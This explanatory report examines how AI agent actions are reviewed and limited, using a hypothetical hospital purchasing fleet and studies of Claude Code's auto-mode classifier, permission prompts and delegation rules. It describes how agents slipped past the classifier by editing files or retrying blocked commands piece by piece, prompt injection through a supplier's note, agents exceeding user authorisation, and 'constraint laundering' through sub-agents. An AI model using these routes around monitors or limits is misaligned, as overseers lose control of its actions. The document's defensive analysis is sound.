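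The 90% figure assumes that the company picks cases without knowing which are riskiest. In the earlier example, where ten of the day's 100 tradeoffs carried most of the risk, reviewing those ten prevented about 20 of the 25 errors. Good risk estimates could therefore reduce the number of reviewers needed by 80–90%. However, Azevedo assumes that the catch rate, c, stays fixed however much people review. If reviewers tire as they take on more cases, c falls and the share they need to review rises further.

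Where the company puts its reviewers also matters. Azevedo recommends correcting errors early in a chain of work, because one correction protects every later step that depends on it. For the purchasing company, checking a new entry in the parts database could prevent the same mistake in orders from all 50 agents. Azevedo also reconstructed a partly real software workflow with 2,400 items, where improving an early review stage made more sense than putting more effort into the final approval.

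The rest of the evidence comes from simulations built on the theory's own assumptions, so it shows that the mathematics is consistent but doesn't show that the advice works in a company. In those simulations, losing review capacity lowered quality by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, while correlations between errors lowered it by only 0.008. The San Francisco blackout is a reason to doubt the second figure, because a shared cause exhausted review capacity there.

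Successful review can also hide how weak an agent is, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the finished work might give the agent more authority than it deserves. In the purchasing company, reviewers who saw every high-stakes tradeoff and caught 89% of the errors would cut the number of errors from 25 a year to about 3. A manager might conclude that the agents had improved and remove the reviewers, and the number would go back up to 25. Azevedo therefore recommends recording both what each agent proposed before review and what the company finally did.

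## What human and automated reviewers catch

The benefit of any review depends on the catch rate. The calculations for the purchasing fleet have used human reviewers' rate of 13.6% for a poor reviewer and a program's rate of 89% for a good one. Both rates come from a single experiment.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission, by default, before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, using a language model to judge each proposed action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real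 one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
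|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could block a command, the two together would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is barely more than the classifier would stop alone, because people caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands presumably looked less dangerous to both.

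At these rates, a classifier would miss about 2.8 of the purchasing fleet's 25 harmful errors a year, and having a person also check all 25,000 high-stakes tradeoffs would lower that to 2.6. The company would prevent one more error every seven years, at a cost of about $8.8 million in reviewers' time. That is far too much to spend to prevent a $100,000 mistake, but perhaps not to prevent a patient's death.

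Who makes the final decision matters much more. If the classifier only flags commands and a person decides whether to block them, the system blocks a command only when the classifier flags it and the person rejects it, which happened in 137 cases, or 13%. A flag might make people more careful, so the true figure could be higher, but a company that lets people overrule a good classifier may lose most of the classifier's benefit.

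Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells the agent, built the classifier, and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most paid plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted a database.

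People may take more care when the system is theirs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overrate their own care, but an engineer guarding a live database would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how much more.

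Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

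Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. These figures don't measure how often users catch mistakes, since most requests are harmless and users probably reject many plans as a matter of taste. Still, a plan seems to give people more to disagree with than a single command does. The purchasing company could try asking its reviewers to assess a plan for covering a valve shortage, along with the alternatives the agent considered, instead of a single order.

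### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

An independent test of an earlier version of auto mode had a very different result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that version. Reading files and editing them inside the project required no check. Most other actions went to the classifier, which first made a quick yes-or-no judgement that erred towards blocking, then reasoned at more length about any it flagged. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, and withheld the output of the commands because it might contain an attacker's instructions.

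The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a harder test, with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old code branches, restart services or clear stored files. Many were deliberately vague. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds colleagues' jobs with similar names. For every request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%.

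Of those 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items, and edits inside the project required no check. Ji and colleagues do not think the agent was trying to evade the classifier.

The other 64 misses are more troubling. The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it received and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at separating the two. The agent sometimes retried a blocked command piece by piece, which inflates the 32% figure, but the classifier would still be poor if that figure were much lower. Auto mode as a whole was more cautious but no more accurate when the targets were live systems instead of test systems. It let through 75% of unsafe actions instead of 88%, but it also blocked 35% of safe ones instead of 9%.

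The 81% and Anthropic's figures come from different test sets, so they don't contradict each other. In the August study, a careful reader could see from the text alone that the commands were dangerous. In the stress test, a command to cancel a colleague's job looks the same as one to cancel the user's own, and the classifier did not receive the list that would tell them apart. Anthropic had noticed a related weakness in the 52 real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

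The stress test has limits. Ji and colleagues tested only one agent model, and 78 of the 115 misses involved clearing out stored files. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. No people took the test, so it doesn't show that they would have done better.

An order for the untested valve is more like the stress test than the August study. The supplier is real, the price is normal and the dimensions are right. The danger is that nobody has tried the valve in this ventilator. That fact is in the engineering records, so a program that reviews only the order can't catch the problem, however capable it is. It would be safer to have the program look up the part in the company's own records than to give it everything the agent has read. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and command output.

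### Rarer errors and harder decisions

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

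Several differences could explain this. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire. Above all, 7 of the 18 actions were wrong, and people who expect problems will look for them. It is also debatable whether some of the seven were wrong. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome.

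In another group, a language model screened the actions and passed only the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, along with 3 of the 11 legitimate ones. Participants approved 46% of the seven. They blocked no more overreach than the first group, even though they had fewer prompts and most deserved a refusal. A third group, which wrote its own permission rules in advance, blocked less than either. If the model had blocked the doubtful actions itself, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions and the three legitimate ones.

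At a 59.6% catch rate, human reviewers would stop about 15 of the purchasing fleet's 25 errors. Each review would save about $60 on average and cost $50. But Yan's participants also blocked 6% of the legitimate actions, and if each mistaken block cost the company $2,000, that would add an average of $118 to the cost of a review. Reviewing every tradeoff would then lose money, so the company would do better to have people review only the riskiest ones.

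The fleet's reviewers would also face much rarer errors than Yan's participants did. One tradeoff in 1,000 goes wrong, so each of the three reviewers, handling over 8,000 cases a year, would see about eight errors. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. The closest evidence is Anthropic's 5% catch rate after 50 prompts, but errors were still more common in that test because every session included a dangerous command.

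Other differences favour the fleet's reviewers. A developer answering a prompt has other work to do, whereas the company pays its reviewers to spend ten minutes on each case. The reviewers also know hospital supplies and understand that a patient may depend on their answer. Anthropic measured its 13.6% and 89% rates on routine commands with one obviously harmful command among them, so those rates may not hold for a rare decision about a ventilator.

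A catch rate covers only choices that competent buyers would agree are wrong, so a real tradeoff may not have one. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants could always avoid harm by refusing, but refusing to order the valve may itself cause harm. For other choices, the company would have to judge its reviewers by whether they considered the right facts, which none of these experiments measured.

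### Why people approve what they should block

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on why people supervise machines poorly. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is anchoring, in which seeing the system's answer first pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Repeated approvals also cause fatigue. These effects reinforce one another, because a reviewer who has approved 50 good orders is both tired and more inclined to trust the next one.

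In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than one in ten of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned their AI agent against them. Expertise isn't a reliable protection, since specialists were sometimes easier to fool.

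To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. A buyer at the purchasing company would read about the shortage, choose between the available valves and only then learn which one the agent had picked. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. But it also shows where the buyer and the agent disagree, and those cases probably deserve a second opinion.

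Poor review could also make later agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a new model, the model may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve. This danger is plausible, but the paper that describes it argues a position and offers no measurements.

Sometimes the reviewer is attentive but has too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Another 80 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. These users never saw the prompt, so better information in it would not have helped them.

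### Showing the consequences of an action

Poor information is the biggest problem when the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to object.

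An experiment published in November 2026 tested what such a prompt should show. Eighty volunteers, split equally between four interfaces, each made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
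| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fourth interface quoted the user's restriction and stated, in effect, that the attachment came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. The statement linked to the steps it was based on, and the reviewer had to judge whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

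Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, harmful approval rates for the last two interfaces differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the two interfaces did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

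The purchasing company could apply the idea to the rush for valves after the factory fire. A reviewer would have better grounds to stop the 38th order for 40 valves if the screen showed that the order would bring the day's total to 1,520, when the distributor has only 1,500. A similar display might have helped the customer service agents that together paid out more than their cap.

Better displays also take longer to read. Decisions took twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description. If the purchasing company's reviews took 20 minutes instead of 10, its three reviewers could handle only 9 an hour, fewer than the 12.5 that arrive.

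The experiment can't show how well such a display would work when violations are rare. Hossain and colleagues expect the main danger then to become habituation, the gradual loss of attention to a repeated prompt. They also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could create the automation bias it was meant to prevent. The program that generated their summaries detected 89% of violations in a separate test. For the other 11%, a reviewer might get no warning and be reassured by that.

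### Keeping reviewers in practice

Even a rested, well-informed reviewer can lose the skill to recognise an error, as Bainbridge predicted in 1983. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI detection, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in doctors' effort might explain some of the fall.

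Gan and Gan argue that a better automatic checker can leave an organisation with less skilled staff, even if its managers plan sensibly. Practice costs money, and while the checker works well, extra human skill prevents few additional errors. In their numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. Gan and Gan chose the example's assumptions to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures don't estimate what would happen in a real company.

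Retraining people after a failure takes time. If training takes four months to work and skill declines by 10% a month, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs, or it will run short before the training works. Accepting more false alarms can help in the meantime. In the same example, letting reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection during the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

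Some industries require practice by law. A licensed reactor operator in the United States has to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days. The purchasing company could have its buyers resolve some shortages each month without seeing an agent's recommendation. Otherwise, if the company that supplies its classifier had an outage, people would have to catch errors they had not looked for in years.

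Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors. Planting errors makes them less rare and lets the company measure how often reviewers catch them. Suppose the company gives each of its three reviewers one deliberately bad order a day. The share of bad orders would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 33, while the reviewers' utilisation would rise only from 69% to 72%. The 750 tests a year would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. With only the 25 real errors, the margin would be about 20 points, and the company would learn about some of those errors only after a patient came to harm.

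The company would have to block every planted test order automatically in case a reviewer approved it. Reviewers might also learn to recognize planted orders and catch those without catching real bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the results. A missed test should lead to a break or more training, because reviewers who fear being punished for a miss have a reason to block everything.

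### When the reviewer resembles the agent

Automatic reviewers don't get tired, but they may make the same mistakes as the agent. In the stress test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic says also runs the classifier. If Sonnet interprets "the stale jobs" as including a colleague's job when it acts, it may interpret the phrase the same way when it reviews. Ji and colleagues did not test a classifier built on another model, so their results can't separate this effect from that of the missing information.

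Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that using one language model to guard another is circular, because hidden instructions that manipulate the agent may also manipulate the reviewer. They add that no model, however capable, can supply facts about the user's wishes that the user never wrote down. They conclude that people are indispensable and note that none of the 21 commercial agent systems they examined by April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

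Auto mode now comes close to doing that, although it goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The August study also weakens the practical side of Wang and colleagues' argument. The testers could have refused a command that nobody wanted, but 86% approved it. Wang and colleagues are right, however, that some facts are available only to a person. If a hospital plans to retire its old ventilators next week, the classifier can't take that into account unless somebody provides the information.

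The 89% catch rate reveals little about whether the classifier shares Claude's blind spots, because the experimenters chose the dangerous commands. Testing that requires mistakes Claude made itself, like the 52 real cases. The classifier missed 17% of those, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Dividing the first rate by the second, as Ghanem suggests, gives about 1.6, where a ratio of 1 would mean no shared weakness. But the two tests used different versions of the classifier and different kinds of action, so the ratio could easily reflect those differences.

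Using the same model as agent and reviewer can still help. As the Mythos 5 incident showed, a second copy without the first one's goal may catch much that the first explained away. It would help less with information missing from both copies' training data, such as a safety notice published after their training ended.

Different kinds of reviewers can still make the same mistakes. The human testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Attacks designed by outsiders may reveal more mistakes. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to design attacks that would get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

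The purchasing company could measure the problem by replaying past shortages with agents built on two different models, collecting each model's errors, and having both models review all of them. If each model missed 40% of its own errors but only 20% of the other's, the company should have each review the other's orders. If each missed 40% of both sets, the errors would be hard to catch for some other reason, such as a fact missing from the parts database, and a second model would not help until someone supplied that fact.

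## Delegating authority within fixed limits

A reviewer who approves nearly everything still has the right to refuse, but the agent is in effect making the decisions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed the same situation between bosses and subordinates in 1997, calling the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Superiors have real authority only over proposals they know enough about to judge. For the rest, they usually do best to accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation.

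In a simplified version of their model, E is the chance that the superior learns enough to choose well, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate has real authority over a share (1 − E)e of decisions. If the best choice is worth B to the company, and the subordinate's favourite is the best choice with probability α, the company can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. With E at 20%, e at 100% and α at 90%, this is 92% of B. Approving without checking can therefore work well on average, even though the superior controls only one decision in five.

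Reviewers who take on more decisions have less time for each, so E falls. If the purchasing company gave its three reviewers the final word on all 10,000 daily decisions, each decision would get less than nine seconds of one person's time. The reviewers would have real authority over almost none of the decisions, despite having formal authority over all of them. Aghion and Tirole saw one advantage in overload, since a subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to look for good ideas. That hardly applies to AI agents, which presumably don't try less hard because somebody may overrule them.

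Even a reviewer with plenty of time can lose real authority if the agent chooses which options to show. In the valve example, the agent might offer the buyer two untested valves and leave out the option of borrowing tested ones from another hospital. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls this control over the options "selection power". It proposes that a program outside the agent generate the options, and that doing nothing always be a possible outcome. In simulated financial cases, this design stopped the agent from guaranteeing a result, but some options still came up disproportionately often.

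### Kinds of limit

A fixed limit gives the company back some real authority. People set it once, when they have time to think, and software applies it to every order. The table gives an example of each main kind of limit for the purchasing fleet. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent calls on for part of a job.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Agents can order from the catalogue but cannot browse the web | Harmful orders from the catalogue |
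| Limit per action | No purchase above $1,000 | Many small purchases, or a cheap but dangerous part |
| Cumulative limit | No more than $100,000 a day for all agents together | Which purchases get the money |
| Expiry | Permission to buy a substitute valve lapses after 24 hours | Misuse within the 24 hours |
| Two-person approval | Two buyers must approve any untested life-support part | Mistakes that both buyers make |
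| Inherited limit | A sub-agent never has more authority than the agent that called it | Many sub-agents spending at once |

How well a limit holds depends on where the company enforces it. Besanson ranks a written instruction as the weakest option. A check in the program that passes on the agent's orders is stronger, though the agent may find another route. A tool that itself refuses the order is stronger still, and a control outside the agent's software is the strongest. For the fleet, the bank could decline card payments above $1,000.

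A company might instead train its agents to assign a large penalty to any breach, but a finite penalty can't guarantee compliance. Besanson considers an action that gains G if it goes well and incurs a penalty M if it breaks a rule, which happens with probability ε. Its expected value, (1 − ε)G − εM, is positive whenever ε is below G/(G + M). With a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $1 million, an agent would accept any chance of a breach below about 0.1%.

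Accepting small risks is sometimes reasonable, and a ban on every action that could cause harm would stop all purchases. A fixed limit therefore has to be based on something software can check before an order goes out, such as its price or part number.

Under two-person approval, an order goes ahead only if both people agree to it. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions and about 6% of legitimate ones. Two such reviewers would together block 84% of overreaching actions and 12% of legitimate ones if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably overlap, so both figures would be lower. Two-person approval would also double the fleet's daily reviews from 100 to 200, and its three reviewers can handle only 144. The company could therefore use it only for a small class of orders, such as untested parts for life support.

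Expiry limits how long a mistaken or stolen permission can be used. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design in which authority is short-lived. One component proposes an action, another decides on it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before anything happens. This guarantees that no unauthorised action goes ahead, but only if every route to an action has a checkpoint, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the system carries out exactly the action it verified. Goujon reports no measurements.

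### A spending cap shared by 50 agents

Under the $1,000 limit per purchase, the fleet can still spend $10 million a day across 10,000 decisions. A shared cap of $100,000 a day would cut that maximum by 99%. But the cap allows an average of only $10 per decision, so the company would first have to check what the fleet normally spends. Suppose it normally spends $80,000 a day.

Writing the cap into a policy isn't enough. The customer service agents breached a $40 cap that no software enforced. Having each agent check the total before it pays isn't enough either. Suppose the fleet has spent $99,000 and all 50 agents check at the same moment. Each sees $1,000 left and makes a $1,000 purchase, which is within its own limit. The total is then $149,000, even though every check was accurate when it was made.

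The remedy is to reserve the money before paying, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card:

1. The agent sends a central ledger the order's reference number and the highest price it could come to, including tax and delivery.
2. The ledger adds that price to the money already spent and the money already reserved. If the sum is within $100,000, it records the reservation. It finishes the check and the entry together, before handling any other request.
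3. The payment system pays only against a reservation, only once, and never more than the reserved amount.
4. After payment, the ledger counts the actual price as spent and releases the rest. If the order falls through, it releases the whole amount.

The total of spent and reserved money can then never exceed the cap. If the fleet has spent $98,000 and reserved $1,500, an agent that asks for $400 gets it. The next agent that asks for $400 does not get it, because that would bring the total to $100,300.

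An agent may crash after reserving money, and the ledger can't hold the reservation for ever. But before releasing the money, the ledger has to confirm with the payment system that no payment is still on its way, or the total may go over the cap. A cap that resets at midnight would permit $200,000 of purchases within a few minutes, just before and after the reset, which a rolling 24-hour total avoids. If the ledger goes down, no agent can buy anything, so hospitals need another way to order urgent parts.

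The cap limits how much the agents spend but not what they buy. If they have spent the budget on printer paper by three in the afternoon, the cap will block a $9 ventilator valve. The company could prevent this by setting aside $20,000 for life-support parts. It would also need caps in units other than money. In the rush for valves after the factory fire, a limit of 30 valves per hospital would have divided the distributor's 1,500 equally among the 50 hospitals, which a spending cap could not have done.

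### Passing authority to sub-agents

When one agent calls another, they form a chain that starts with a person or a company. Under Besanson's rule, an action has only the authority that every member of the chain shares. If A(p0) is the set of actions the person or company may take, and A(p1) to A(pk) are the sets for the agents that follow, the last agent may take only the actions in A(p0) ∩ A(p1) ∩ … ∩ A(pk). Adding another agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

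Suppose a purchasing agent may buy approved parts for one hospital, up to $1,000 an order. It calls a shipping agent that may buy anything for any hospital, up to $5,000. While the shipping agent works on this job, it may buy only approved parts for that one hospital, up to $1,000. If the two agents' permissions didn't overlap, the purchase wouldn't go ahead.

Software can easily break this rule by accident. The ordering system may check only the shipping agent's credentials, which are good for $5,000, so the purchasing agent could get around its own limit by ordering through the shipping agent. Besanson uses the term "constraint laundering" for one version of this, in which an agent hands an action it is forbidden to take to another agent that is not forbidden to take it. To prevent this, the ordering system has to receive and check the whole chain of delegation.

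A sub-agent may also lack the information to apply a rule it has inherited. For instance, the shipping agent may not know which ventilator the valve is for. Besanson's solution is to run the check at the last agent in the chain that has the information.

Sub-agents can each inherit an agent's full permissions, but they shouldn't each inherit its full budget. If an agent with $10,000 to spend calls ten sub-agents and each inherits that limit, none has more authority than the agent that called it, but together they could spend $100,000. The agent has to divide its budget among them, or all of them have to reserve money from the same ledger.

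Permission to use a tool also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not under whose legal authority it acted or who is liable for the result. In a 2024 case they mention, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The purchasing company could hardly expect to do better by blaming an agent for a faulty valve. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, but say the idea still needs to be tested.

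### Limits in a simulated purchasing department

Besanson's design, SARC, enforces rules through a gate that can block an action before it starts, a monitor that can interrupt it while it runs, and an auditor that examines the result and can restrict what the agent does next. Besanson compared SARC with four simpler arrangements in a simulated purchasing department. Each run had 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900, and Besanson repeated the simulation with 50 random seeds. The simulated agent's reward was the total amount it spent, which gave it a strong incentive to break the rules.

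There were three rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and the agent had to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The table shows the average number of breaches and escalations per 1,000 orders.

| | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Times over the 24-hour threshold | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the event | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
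| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Check on large orders only | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| General rules engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

The general rules engine did as well as SARC on the two rules that both systems enforced before the purchase. SARC did better on total spending because Besanson gave only SARC a way to slow purchases down. Besanson acknowledges that a rules engine with the same ability would probably have matched SARC. All three rules ran before or after the purchase, so the simulation did not test enforcement during an action.

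Even under SARC, spending went over the threshold about 99 times per 1,000 orders, because the auditor acts only after a purchase is complete. Besanson treated the threshold as soft, meaning the agent may cross it with a penalty. Checking afterwards would not be enough for the purchasing fleet's $100,000 cap, which is supposed to be absolute.

SARC's zeros also depend on the rules being exact and the software always applying them. When Besanson reran the simulation with a check that missed 10% of the orders it should have stopped and enforcement that failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per 1,000 went through without approval. That is close to what the assumed error rates imply, since 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) is 3.9.

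Besanson concludes that the remaining breaches depend on enforcement errors, not on how often the agent has an opportunity to break a rule. That is true only if enforcement is perfect. Otherwise breaches depend on both, and twice as many oversized orders would lead to about twice as many breaches, so a company still benefits from agents that seldom try to exceed their limits.

A system can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. For example, a €50,000 threshold would never stop an order for a ventilator valve, because the valve costs too little to trigger it. SARC also sent 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person. At that rate, the fleet would escalate 1,600 decisions a day, 11 times as many as its reviewers can handle.

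### When users write the rules

Real rules can easily be as inaccurate as the worst case in Besanson's simulation. Yan used a language model to sort software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting things, and then simulated a ban on each category. These bans failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary tools would probably be lower.

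In the August 2026 experiment on permission rules, Yan avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category by hand, but the rules still gave poor protection. Before the simulated day began, each of the 35 people in the policy group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the 34 people who decided whether to approve each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

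These figures come from the main sample of 113 people. Yan at first assigned participants to groups at random, but 19 of the 35 people in the policy group joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. Among the 94 randomly assigned people, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points.

The protection was weak mostly because of the rules people chose. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

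People in the policy group also approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. This is partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt, but even if those automatic blocks count as refusals, the approval rate falls only to 58%. Perhaps people who had already written rules felt they had made the important decisions, though the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

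A firm "never" rule would often have worked better. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a ban would not have blocked anything the task required. People could not have known this in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose a ban. Other "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but writing them took time, and any overall time saving was too small to be sure of. People felt about equally in control in every group, including the one with the weakest protection.

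The purchasing company could write narrower rules than Yan's participants did and still make the same mistake. For example, a rule that agents must ask before buying a substitute part would send every such decision to the reviewers. If the company listed approved substitutes and banned all others, agents could make most of these decisions without asking.

### Decisions that law and policy reserve for people

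Governments have also set rules about which decisions machines may not make alone. The most detailed is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults, interpret their output, override them, and stop them in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

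Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

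The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the delay only provides more time, because it keeps demands on high-risk systems that Raposo considers excessive.

The high-risk rules in the European Commission's *AI Act* would probably not cover the purchasing fleet even in 2027. The Act's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, sorting job applications and safety components in transport, but not buying supplies. The 2026 amendment also narrowed "safety component" to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems intended only to make a service more efficient. Because the law classifies a system by its intended use, an agent whose mistake could kill a ventilator patient may face fewer legal duties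 than one that sorts job applications.

US military policy permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, if they meet the requirements of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Many of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as certain systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. In the terms used for the fleet, this is delegation within limits, with people making the main decision in advance.

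The commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer in principle. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

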